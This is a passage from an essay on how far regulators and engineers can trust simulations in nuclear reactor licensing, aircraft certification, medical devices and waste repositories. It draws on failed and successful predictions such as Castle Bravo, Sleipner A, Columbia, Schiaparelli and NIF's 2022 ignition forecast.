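In *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, Boyack, Duffey and colleagues describe a method called code scaling, applicability and uncertainty, which estimates the uncertainty in a computer program's predictions of a reactor accident. Experts rank the physical processes in the accident by importance and check that the program represents the important ones. They compare the program's predictions with experiments of different sizes, because an error that grows from a small facility to a larger one will probably be larger still in the plant. They also vary the uncertain inputs to see how much the predicted peak temperature changes.

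### What 59 runs cover

For that last step, analysts often use a theorem that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in the 1940s. They run the program 59 times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from its range, and report the highest temperature. By the same arithmetic as for 59 clean tests, they can be 95 per cent confident that this figure exceeds at least 95 per cent of the temperatures the program could produce. The method needs 59 runs whether there are ten uncertain inputs or a hundred, which makes it attractive when each run is slow.

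Westinghouse built order statistics into a nuclear licensing method called ASTRUM. According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, analysts have applied ASTRUM to large pipe breaks at a significant number of operating plants. They need 59 simulation runs for 95 per cent confidence that one limit is met, and 124 runs for the same confidence that the temperature, oxidation and hydrogen limits are all met together.

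Using so few runs gives a rough estimate that is usually too high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tried the method on a bell curve whose true 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The method gave 2.313, about 41 per cent too high. If the average peak is 1,600 degrees and the standard deviation is 100, analysts would typically report 1,831 degrees when the true 95th percentile is 1,765.

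The maximum from a set of 59 runs falls below the true 95th percentile about one time in 20. A team that draws three separate sets and reports the lowest of the three maximums therefore has a 14 per cent chance, rather than 5 per cent, of understating that percentile. The regulator needs to know how many sets the team ran as well as the result it reported.

All 59 runs also use the same program. If it leaves out a process that adds 150 degrees, every peak will be 150 degrees too low, and doing 59,000 runs would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Analysts can widen the range of an input to allow for an error in the equations, but only if they already suspect the error.

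The limit itself can also be out of date. Researchers found new ways for cladding to become brittle during a loss-of-coolant accident, which prompted the new criteria in the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*. The agency has not adopted them. In July 2025 it rejected Ralph Meyer's 2022 petition for a change, and a year later the 17 per cent limit still stood. A company could predict the oxidation perfectly and satisfy the rule, but still have cladding more brittle than the people who chose the limit expected.

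After approval, the company has to keep looking for mistakes in its program. At least once a year, it must report any error that affects the calculated temperature, and if the effect is more than 50 °F, it must do so within 30 days. Errors in opposite directions are added together, so one that raises the temperature by 30 degrees and another that lowers it by 30 count as 60 and fall under the 30-day deadline. This is sensible, because two errors that cancel in one accident may not cancel in another. But nearly all this feedback concerns the program rather than real accidents, because large pipe breaks hardly ever happen.

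The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would let a company ask the agency to approve its process for verifying programs, validating them and estimating their uncertainty. If the agency approved it, the company could make some changes to its methods without a separate review. The chairman hoped to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

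The NRC expects approving the process to help advanced reactors in particular, because they often lack large experimental databases. Demanding as much evidence as existing plants have would require a lot of testing and delay the new reactors. Companies could instead improve their methods with data from the first reactors in operation. Approving the process makes sense for a familiar reactor with plenty of experimental data, and it would save everyone time. It is harder to justify for a new type, because a good process can reveal that a company lacks the measurements it needs but can't supply them. Symons and Alvarado's warning that reliable methods don't guarantee a reliable product also applies. The NRC accepts part of this, since it would require a process tailored to each method.

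### Airliners: flying most of the way

Airliners are the most fully tested of these systems. Pilots fly the complete aircraft before it carries passengers. But they can't test every combination of weight, altitude, weather and broken part, and they shouldn't try to find the speed at which the wing breaks off.

Aircraft manufacturers use simulation to check for *flutter* at speeds beyond those they test in flight. Flutter is a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing within seconds. Test pilots take a new airliner up to its design dive speed, which is faster than any airline will fly it, but the manufacturer has to show that it would be free of flutter at speeds up to 15 per cent higher. The pressure of the airflow rises with the square of the speed, so at the top of that range it is 32 per cent greater than in any test flight.

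To check for flutter at speeds above those flown, aircraft engineers use a simulation that they have compared with ground vibration tests and flight tests. If it correctly predicted how quickly vibrations died away at each speed flown, there is good reason to trust it at slightly higher speeds. *Accelerating Aircraft Verification and Certification through an Integrated Virtual and Physical Testing* (2026) presents a flutter check of this kind and argues for combining tests with simulation because each can miss problems.

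*Certification by analysis* means showing by calculation, instead of some or all physical tests, that an aircraft meets a requirement. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has published recommendations on using models to reduce flight testing. According to a summary from GlobalSpec, they cover performance, handling, static loads and stability against flutter. For example, a manufacturer might test take-offs at a few weights and calculate the results for weights in between.

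When assessing a structure's strength, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers how closely it resembles structures that engineers have already tested. Its guidance, in *Additional information and links*, treats a structure as new unless the manufacturer justifies putting it in another class. The justification should consider how accurate or cautious the analysis is, and include a "comparison of the structure under investigation with previously tested structure". Where test results and analysis disagree, engineers should find out why. The guidance rightly puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which has to test if it can't show a resemblance.

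The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long accepted something similar for passenger seats, which have to protect people in a crash at 16 times the force of gravity. A manufacturer that has crash-tested one seat can use a validated model to show that a modified version also passes. Patrick Safarian, a fatigue specialist at the FAA, went further in a talk covered by Digital Engineering's *Live from CAASE*, saying that people can learn much more from a good validated analysis than from a test. He is right in one way, because a test gives readings only where someone attached a gauge and only for the loads applied, but engineers still have to run tests to validate the analysis.

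Written guidance on using simulation to certify aircraft is still patchy. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020) is a proposed, non-binding memorandum on the structures of large aeroplanes. SAE International's *ARP7094 Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) deals mainly with new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, and doesn't cover structures. The FAA is backing an industry effort to write a general standard. EASA's *Reliability of Composite Analysis* says that physical testing still dominates for composite airframes, and that this approach has achieved acceptable safety but led to rising costs and delays.

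After approval, regulators can issue airworthiness directives, which order airlines to inspect or modify an aircraft or fly it more slowly. Slides by EASA (2026) list several that concern flutter. The causes include a missing pin in an aileron, worn or badly lubricated parts, damaged dampers, and water trapped in the tail. A simulation of the aircraft as designed doesn't include these faults. Engineers could simulate a missing pin or trapped water quite easily, but only after somebody had thought of the fault or found it in an aircraft.

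### A heart pump in three versions

Medical device companies often include simulations in their applications to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a way to decide how good a simulation has to be, drawing heavily on V&V 40, another ASME standard. The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms but not standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*.

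The company first writes down the question it has to answer and exactly what the simulation will contribute. It then rates the risk of relying on the simulation, which depends on how much the simulation influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs.

Take an invented blood pump. Its spinning blades can tear red blood cells, so the company has to show that the damage stays below a score of 10. The usual bench test circulates blood through the pump for several hours and measures what leaks out of the broken cells. The company could use a simulation in any of these ways:

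| Use of the simulation | What happens if it is wrong | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of 12 blade shapes, then bench-test the pump that will go on sale | The bench test shows too much damage, and the company has wasted some time | A finer grid, and one comparison with an older pump |
| Decide which of three pump sizes does most damage, then bench-test only that size | The worst size may go on sale without a test | Comparisons with several older sizes, showing that the simulation ranks them correctly |
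| Replace the bench test | Nothing catches the error before patients use the pump | Measurements of flow and blood damage at several speeds, estimates of every uncertainty, and checks on variation between pumps |

The second use is riskier than the first because the simulation determines what gets bench-tested, so the test can't correct the simulation's ranking. A company that rated the simulation's influence as low just because a bench test follows would be underestimating that influence.

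The evidence needed also depends on how much harm an error could cause. A surgical team may use a blood pump for a few hours while staff monitor the patient's blood. If the same pump supports a failing heart at home for months, an error could kill the patient before anybody noticed, so home use would need much better evidence.

Suppose the company wants to replace the bench test for the surgical version with simulation. On an older pump, at flows of three to five litres a minute, the measured damage was never more than 15 per cent above the simulated value. For the new pump at five litres, the simulation gives a score of 8. Adding 15 per cent gives 9.2, which is under the limit. But surgeons sometimes need six litres, where the simulation gives 9, and adding 15 per cent gives 10.4, which is over the limit. The 15 per cent also may not apply at six litres, because it comes from lower flows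 and different blades. The company could test the pump at six litres, redesign it, or ask for approval only up to five.

The method's main benefit is that it makes people state what they are relying on. It ranks the uses but doesn't set how much evidence is enough for each. The company proposes an amount, and the FDA's reviewers judge whether it is enough. After approval, manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and common faults in a pump that thousands of patients use will show up fairly quickly.

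### Ten thousand years in salt

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico holds radioactive waste from American weapons work, mostly contaminated clothing, tools and equipment. Workers bury it in a thick bed of salt 2,150 feet underground, according to EPA (2022). Salt flows slowly under pressure, so it should close around the drums and seal them in.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much radioactivity may escape over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding the limit must be less than one in ten, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limit must be less than one in a thousand. Researchers can measure how fast salt creeps and how readily plutonium dissolves in brine. Predictions beyond the first few decades come from a *performance assessment*, a set of simulations that calculates the probability of different releases.

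The assessment deals with two sorts of uncertainty. Analysts sample many possible values for quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the solubility of plutonium, and many possible futures for events that may or may not happen. The most important such event is somebody drilling into the waste while looking for oil or gas. If drillers hit it five times on average in 10,000 years, the chance that they never hit it is below 1 per cent, so the important question is how much waste they would bring up.

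Nobody can know how much people will drill in the year 9000, so the EPA requires analysts to assume that drilling continues at the past century's rate for the surrounding region. This convention makes the calculation possible and lets everyone check it, but it is not a prediction. The final probabilities therefore depend partly on the salt and partly on the regulator's assumption.

The legal test is correspondingly modest. When the EPA approved two new disposal areas in 2025, it found a "reasonable expectation" that the site would stay within the 10,000-year limits, according to Energy Central's *EPA okays DOE expansion of New Mexico nuclear waste project*. The agency also tests the assessment by having analysts change its assumptions. Its 2022 decision, *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, covers runs with different solubilities and others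 in which several geological and chemical values change together. Changing values together is better than changing them one at a time because two changes can do more harm together than separately.

EPA's approval of the site is never final while the site is open. The agency first certified it in 1998 and recertified it in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022, each time with an updated assessment (EPA, *WIPP Certification and Recertification*). The agency expected the next application by 26 November 2026. The Energy Department, which runs the site, must also report planned changes. When it asked to add two disposal areas, which would bring the total to 12, it first analysed a site with 19. EPA asked for a separate analysis of 12 so that it could judge the site actually under review (EPA, 2025).

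The two areas replace space lost mainly because of an accident in 2014, when a drum burst underground after workers at Los Alamos had packed it with an unsuitable cat litter. The accident shows that a drum's contents can differ from those listed in its paperwork. It doesn't contradict the performance assessment, which covers the period after the site closes.

Recertification can correct the model when researchers learn more about salt or the waste. It can hardly check the prediction, because the 28 years since 1998 are less than 0.3 per cent of the period predicted. It also doesn't settle every dispute over the site. According to KRWG's *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab pose* (2026), New Mexico moved to revoke the state permit in 2026 because it wanted the federal government to deal with some 2,600 drums still at Los Alamos.

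### How far is it from the nearest test?

| | Tested | Simulated | Demanded of the simulation | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Components and scaled-down accidents | The full-size accident | Prescribed pessimism, or comparison with experiments and a stated uncertainty | Reports of errors in the program |
| Airliner | The whole aircraft, over most conditions | Cases between and somewhat beyond the tests | Agreement with tests on the same or a similar design | Directives after faults and accidents |
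| Medical device | The device on a bench, and sometimes in patients | Tests that the company wants to reduce or replace | More evidence where the simulation matters more and an error would do more harm | Reports of injuries, and recalls |
| Repository | Salt, brine and waste, for decades at most | 10,000 years | Release probabilities under assumptions partly set by rule | Recertification, normally every five years |

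All four regulators give a simulation the most credit when someone has tested a similar case. An engineer can calculate the strength of a wing slightly longer than one already tested, but a wing made of a new material in a new shape has to go into a test rig. The pump's record at five litres a minute is better evidence of how it will perform at five litres than at six.

The repository is hard to certify because nobody has tested anything like it for nearly as long as it must last. The salt is about 250 million years old, so flowing water can't have dissolved it in that time. This is only partial evidence that the repository will last, because the salt had no shafts or steel drums in it for nearly all of that period.

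Nobody has a general formula for how far a new case is from a tested one, and the weapons laboratories don't have one for warheads either. A rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 at least makes reactor applicants describe the differences. A company can now support its application for a commercial reactor with data from demonstration reactors that the military or the Energy Department oversaw. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, the company has to identify differences in design, site or hazards between the commercial and demonstration reactors that could affect safety.

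Opponents of the rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that some of the data might be classified and that military projects may accept different risks. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports the agency's answer that it will still review every application independently. It also reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had been losing its most experienced people. That is a reason to doubt the reviews, because judging which differences matter takes experience.

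### Did tests and models make flying safe?

The sociologist John Downer thinks certification gets too much of the credit for the reliability of airliners. In *Rational Accidents*, he argues that engineers' tests and models have limits that no amount of rigour removes, so even the best assessment may contain errors that nobody can detect. Engineers always have to judge whether a test resembles real use closely enough, and that judgement can be wrong. By this reasoning, nobody should be able to build a machine that fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours and know that they have done it, yet airliners do seem to be about that reliable.

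Downer attributes the industry's reliability to experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so most of a new airliner's design has already been used for millions of flight hours on older ones. Investigators study every crash, and manufacturers and airlines correct what they find. The assessments before approval describe reliability that older aircraft have already established in service.

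*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines Aloha Airlines flight 243. In 1988, part of the roof of an old Boeing 737 tore off in flight over Hawaii, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had designed the fuselage so that a tear would stop before it grew too long, but they had not anticipated that many small cracks along one joint could link up. Their theory was incomplete, though not through carelessness, and the gap became apparent only as the fleet aged. Afterwards the industry changed how it inspects old aircraft.

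In *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), Downer contrasts airliners with reactors. The world's airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so the industry can accumulate a few billion hours within decades. There are only some 400 power reactors, of many designs. They would have to run for about 750 years without a serious accident to show, from their operating record alone, that such accidents happen less than once in 100,000 years of running a reactor. Nobody wants reactor engineers to learn from a long series of accidents. Downer concludes that reactor engineers can't claim the assurance that aviation has, even if they do the same kind of analysis just as carefully.

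Concorde carried passengers for 24 years before its first fatal crash in 2000, and many people thought it was exceptionally safe. But the fleet was tiny and had made only about 80,000 flights. By the statistical rule of three, that many flights without a fatal crash show only, with 95% confidence, that the fatal crash rate was below about one in 27,000 flights, which would be a terrible rate for an ordinary airliner.

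Some reactor calculations can be defended well against Downer's argument. A loss-of-coolant calculation estimates how hot the cladding would get if a certain pipe broke. That is narrower than the claim he attacks, and scaled experiments provide direct evidence about it. His argument is much more damaging to an overall accident rate, which has to include every way the plant could fail, listed or not.

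Reactor operators also learn without having meltdowns, because pumps, valves and diesel generators fail often enough to study and operators share reports of near misses. Downer himself has suggested that control room staff could learn from the way airlines use close calls. An airliner whose wing has failed has nothing comparable to a reactor's containment building, which may hold in most of the radioactivity even if the core melts, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979.

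Downer's account of aviation may also undervalue tests. Airliners have gained jet engines, computerised controls and composite wings, and flying has become safer throughout. If safety depended only on experience, each of these changes should have made flying much more dangerous. Downer can answer that manufacturers introduced them gradually, often after years of military use. Still, tests and models made the first versions good enough to learn from, and investigators use models to work out why an aircraft crashed.

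The Boeing 737 MAX suggests that changing a design slowly doesn't guarantee safety either. It descended from an aircraft that first flew in 1967, but Boeing added software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The plane's resemblance to earlier 737s was little help in judging the new software.

For existing reactors, then, Downer's argument is more a reason to distrust very small accident probabilities than to dismiss the cooling calculations. The argument is stronger for new reactor types. The NRC makes nearly the same distinction in its proposal, between the current fleet, which has decades of operating data, and advanced designs, which often have little. If the builders of advanced reactors want to learn from experience as aviation did, they will need to start with reactors small enough, and far enough from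 towns, that people could tolerate the harm from mistakes.

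## How well have simulated predictions held up when they were finally checked?

Reactor engineers rarely learn whether they calculated the effects of a large pipe break correctly. In other fields, real events have shown whether the calculations were right, sometimes with heavy losses. In some of these cases, engineers could have corrected the prediction beforehand with a second computer run or a laboratory measurement, but in others they probably couldn't have done so without trying the real thing.

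### The reaction that designers left out

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers had calculated a yield of about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the boat's crew died that September.

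About 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers treated lithium-7 as inert. But a neutron with enough energy also breaks lithium-7 into tritium and helium and frees another neutron, and fusion neutrons have about five times the energy needed. The extra tritium fused, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

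The equations left out the reaction, so a finer grid or a faster computer wouldn't have helped. Physicists could have measured the reaction in a laboratory by firing fast neutrons at lithium-7, and understanding that one ingredient better could have closed much of the gap between prediction and result without any explosion. But somebody first had to doubt that lithium-7 was inert, just as somebody had to think of the wax in the generator's diesel.

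Bravo was one of six explosions in its series, and the designers' predictions for the series erred in both directions. Romeo yielded 11 megatons when they expected about 4, again partly because of lithium-7. Koon yielded 0.11 megatons when they expected about 1, so that prediction was too high by a factor of nine. Nectar yielded 1.7 megatons, close to the expected 1.8.

### A grid that was too coarse

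The concrete base of Norway's Sleipner A gas platform was a cluster of 24 cells. Where three round cells met, they enclosed a small triangular space open to the sea. The deeper the base sat, the harder the water in these spaces pushed on the surrounding walls. On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the base in a fjord near Stavanger to prepare it for its deck when one of these walls gave way at a depth of about 65 metres. Everyone got off, but the base sank and broke up. The loss was around $700 million.

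The designers had used the finite element method, which divides a structure into small blocks. Investigators from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF found that the blocks around the three-cornered spaces were too large and badly shaped. As a result, the calculated shear force, which tends to slide one part of a wall past another, was 47 per cent too low. The designers therefore made the walls too weak, and they had also anchored some of the steel badly.

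Known physics was enough to find this mistake. In many such methods, the error falls with the square of the block size, so a force that should be 100 would come out as 53 on the coarse grid and 88 with blocks half as wide. An increase of two-thirds between two runs would have worried anybody. The error may not fall so predictably with badly shaped blocks, but a second grid would probably still have given a noticeably different answer, and a hand calculation might have too.

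After the accident, engineers repeated the analysis with a better grid and found that the wall should fail at 62 metres. They already knew it had failed at 65 metres, but the result suggests that the original equations were adequate and that the designers had solved them badly.

### Four hundred times too large

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had the two weeks in between to work out what the foam might have done.

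The official inquiry, in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), describes how they went about it. Analysts at Boeing estimated the size and speed of the foam from film of the launch, and their estimates later proved remarkably accurate. They then used a program called Crater, which calculates how deep a piece of debris will dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles:

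depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρ_tile^(1/6))

L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, ρ is its density, and V is its speed at right angles to the surface. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S is the tile's strength. The formula comes from work on tiny meteoroids in 1966. Engineers later adapted it to tiles and compared it with tests using small pieces of debris.

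| | Range in which Crater applied | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

Taken one at a time, the foam's proportions, density and speed were all within the range tested for the formula, but its diameter was three times the tested maximum. By volume, the foam was 400 times larger than anything in the tests. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed they could hit the shuttle.

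For the tiles, Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile itself, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in the small tests, and because it ignored the tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were correct, but the small tests were weak evidence of how Crater would perform for a block 400 times larger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board says that Crater's precision outside its limits is unknown.

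The team used a similar formula for the wing's leading edge, which is made of carbon panels instead of tiles. Earlier engineers had matched this formula to tests with ice in 1984. It predicted that debris would go through a panel at any angle above 15 degrees. Only one of the 15 possible impacts the team considered was on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers concluded that a panel would survive foam at that angle. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

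Crater's alarming result concerned the tiles, but the fatal damage was to the leading edge, so the accident doesn't show that Crater was right. Both formulas were used so far outside their tested range that they could show neither danger nor safety, and the sensible response was to inspect the wing. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat protection, emailed a manager to ask whether the crew would do so, but he never got an answer.

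NASA could have closed this gap before the flight, but it would have needed both a better program and a test. Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) reports that investigators fired foam at part of a wing that July and punched a hole in it. Engineers also matched a more detailed, physics-based program to a test on one of the carbon panels and then used it to predict other impacts, according to *Test and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing*. Such programs existed before the accident, but NASA and Boeing hadn't approved them for this purpose because comparing them with tests would take time.

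Managers also had a reason to think the tests unnecessary. They had kept flying after earlier foam losses, partly because 112 flights had passed without dangerous damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, called this reasoning "lousy" in an email while Columbia was in orbit. The formula for clean runs supports her criticism: if the flights were alike, 112 without such damage still leave room for a risk of up to 2.6 per cent per flight, which is high for a crewed mission.

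### Two landings on Mars

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander reached Mars on 19 October 2016. Its heat shield worked and its parachute opened. But as the parachute filled, the lander swung faster than simulations had predicted, and its rotation sensor stayed at its maximum reading for about a second. The software used that maximum as the rotation rate for the whole second, even though the lander was swinging back and forth. As a result, its estimate of the lander's tilt was wrong by about 165 degrees, so it calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

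A radar measured the distance to the ground along its beam, and the software multiplied this by the cosine of the tilt to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so the altitude came out negative. The software responded as if the lander were already on the ground. It released the parachute, fired the braking rockets for about three seconds instead of thirty, and let the lander fall from nearly four kilometres up.

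ESA's inquiry blamed the modelling of the parachute, among other things, for allowing too little uncertainty about how the lander would move. How a parachute opens at supersonic speed in thin air is hard to simulate and expensive to test, so better understanding might have improved the model without fully correcting it. The software error was much easier to prevent. The software calculated that the lander was underground while it was still in the air, and a check for impossible altitudes could have caught this without any model of the parachute. Engineers could also have simulated the software's response to a saturated sensor before the flight. When they did so after the crash, they reproduced the failure.

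When NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, a rocket-powered platform lowered the one-tonne rover to the ground on cords. Engineers couldn't rehearse the whole landing on Earth. They tested the radar on a helicopter and a jet, opened the parachute in a wind tunnel, and relied on simulations to predict how the parts would work together. They later calculated from flight data that the rover had landed about 2.4 kilometres from its target, well inside the predicted landing ellipse of 20 by 7 kilometres.

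Curiosity's landing was an impressive success for simulation. But the two missions don't show that NASA simulated well and ESA badly, because NASA had already landed six spacecraft on Mars and had more experience to build on. Downer explains the safety of airliners in the same way. NASA used the method again successfully for the Perseverance rover in 2021, but two successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of three in four.

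### A laser that should have worked

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is the only case here in which the same laboratory made a confident prediction, found that it was badly wrong, spent ten years learning why, and then made a more careful prediction.

NIF fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The walls heat up and give off X-rays, which crush a small capsule of hydrogen fuel inside. The aim was *ignition*, which the National Academy of Sciences defined as getting more energy from fusion than the laser delivers to the target.

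Before NIF, the largest laser used for such work was Nova, built in 1984, which could fire 120 kilojoules. NIF was to fire about 1,800. Computer models developed on smaller lasers predicted that this would be enough for ignition, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*. Science News' *Ignition Failed* also traces much of the confidence to simulations, which used programs of over a million lines. When NIF opened in 2009, George Miller, then the head of Livermore and now a defender of stockpile stewardship, expected ignition "relatively shortly after we turn the facility on". Officials promised it by September 2012.

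An outside panel warned of substantial scientific challenges, and in 2010 GAO reported that independent experts thought ignition unlikely on the first attempt. GAO also criticised Livermore for taking four years to set up a standing committee of outside experts, which would report to Livermore's own director and mostly review work already done. The National Academies had called ignition likely in print in 1997, but a colleague has since told Miller that they privately gave it a 50/50 chance.

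The campaign ended on 30 September 2012 without ignition. The neutron count, which measures how much fusion occurred, was between a third and a tenth of what ignition needed, and the fuel had reached only half the necessary compression. Nuclear News (2013) puts the overall result at about a tenth of ignition conditions. Reviewers for the Department of Energy had already found in July that the simulations were too far from the results to be of much use in choosing the next experiments. They considered this the most important problem to fix.

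Donald Cook, who ran the NNSA's weapons programmes, accepted that accurate codes would have led to ignition, but he saw the failure as no cause for concern about the stockpile, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012). He had a point, because designers can check warhead codes against an archive of full explosions, whereas in 2009 nobody had ignited a capsule. Still, some of the world's best simulation experts had made confident predictions about untested conditions and been wrong.

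### Why the capsules failed

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then built new experiments to study separate parts of the implosion. According to slides from the laboratory, the two main problems were that the X-rays pushed unevenly on the capsule and that small flaws on its surface grew too much as it collapsed.

A simulation by Clark and colleagues, published in 2016, shows how much such problems mattered in one shot from March 2012. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces part of it. The "tent" in the table is the thin membrane that holds the capsule in place.

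| What the simulation includes | Neutrons (trillions) | Times fewer than from a perfect capsule |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect capsule and even X-rays | 33,000 | 1 |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3,900 | 8 |
| The tent only | 2,200 | 15 |
| All the flaws, in two dimensions | 1,100 | 30 |
| All the flaws, in three dimensions | 600 | 55 |
| Measured in the real shot | 420 | 79 |

Surprisingly, a membrane far thinner than a hair could reduce the output by more than nine-tenths. But even the perfect capsule in this simulation would have released only about 90 kilojoules, far short of ignition. That figure follows from the number of neutrons produced, because each fusion reaction produces one neutron and a known amount of energy. Clark and colleagues also knew the measured result before they ran the simulation.

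The main cause also changed with the design. In a September 2013 shot with a differently shaped laser pulse, the tent alone cut the simulated output only fivefold, while the uneven X-rays cut it twentyfold. A team that had concluded from the first shot that the tent mattered most would have been wrong about the second.

In 2009, researchers could have simulated the tent and the uneven X-rays in more detail, given enough computing power. But to know all this in advance, they would also have needed measurements of how real capsules collapse under NIF's conditions, which only NIF could provide. Better understanding beforehand would mostly have shown them how uncertain they should be about their predictions.

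Livermore stepped back to a gentler implosion, which squeezed the fuel less but behaved more like the simulations and produced much more fusion, and then slowly worked upward in stages. According to *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning*, researchers fired over 120 shots with frozen fuel in eight years, and none ignited. In 2016 the NNSA was still unsure whether NIF in its existing form could ever ignite a capsule, according to the American Institute of Physics. Kustowski and colleagues list the changes that eventually helped, including switching from plastic to diamond capsules and later making the capsules larger.

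In August 2021, a shot with 1.9 megajoules of laser energy released 1.35 megajoules. When researchers repeated the shot, the output varied widely because the design was extremely sensitive to small defects.

### A forecast of fifty per cent

Those disappointing repeats gave Livermore's forecasting team several shots at nearly the same design, which let the team estimate how much the results vary by chance.

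Kustowski and colleagues used eight numbers to describe what can go wrong in an implosion, such as how uneven the X-rays are and how much capsule material mixes into the fuel. They ran about 30,000 simulations with different combinations of these numbers. Then they trained a neural network to imitate the simulations, because the next step needs about a million runs and the simulation program is too slow for that.

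The team then worked backwards from each of the 2021 shots, looking for the combinations of faults that would reproduce the measurements. Together these combinations gave them what team member Kelli Humbird described in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* as "a distribution of things that go wrong". They ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, adjusted the neural network to match, and applied the same distribution of faults to get a range of likely yields.

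The method assumes that the new design will have the same faults as the old one, and just as often. The tent shows how risky that assumption can be. But the new design was close to the old one, with 8 per cent more laser energy and a slightly thicker capsule, whereas the 2009 predictions had covered a fifteenfold jump in energy.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* says that the team finished its forecast in late November 2022 and showed it to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. On 5 December the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules, and fusion released 3.15.

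Published accounts give different figures for the chance of ignition:

| Source | 2021 design | December 2022 design |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 17.3% | 50.2% |
| Kustowski and colleagues | 7% | 48% |
| Gizmodo, on the 2025 paper in *Science* | – | 74% |

Before the shot, the team's forecast was about 50 per cent. Imperial College London's talk notice, *Predicting fusion ignition*, gives the same figure for a week beforehand. The 74 per cent comes from the paper that Brian Spears, Humbird and others published in *Science* in August 2025. Humbird told Gizmodo that later changes to the physics in the model had raised the figure from around 50 to around 70. The newer model may well be better, but the team already knew that the shot had worked, so the higher figure doesn't show that the team's original prediction was more accurate.

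The difference between a forecast of 48 per cent and one of 74 per cent affects how strongly ignition supports the team's model. A sceptic who thought the new design no better than the old one would have given ignition a 7 per cent chance. Relative to that sceptic's view, ignition multiplies the odds in favour of the model by about 7 with the actual forecast of 48 per cent, and would have multiplied them by more than 10 with a forecast of 74 per cent. Ignition does not favour the actual forecast over a coin toss, which would have given it a 50 per cent chance.

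A forecast of 50 per cent also risks very little, since nobody could have called it wrong if the shot had failed. The range of yields gives more to check. The team had projected two to three times the 2021 record, or roughly 2.7 to 4.1 megajoules, and the result was inside that range. (Since the model put the chance of exceeding 2.05 megajoules at only about a half, this was presumably the yield to expect if things went well.)

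Humbird herself said at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". A series of forecasts is a better test. Kustowski and colleagues compare later shots at the same laser energy with the range predicted to contain half of them, and say these shots validated the predictions. Checking that claim means counting the shots outside the range as well as those inside, because if nearly all fall inside, the range was too wide. The team also published forecasts for designs not yet fired. They gave one design an 83 per cent chance of ignition and an even chance of yielding between 2.8 and 7.3 megajoules.

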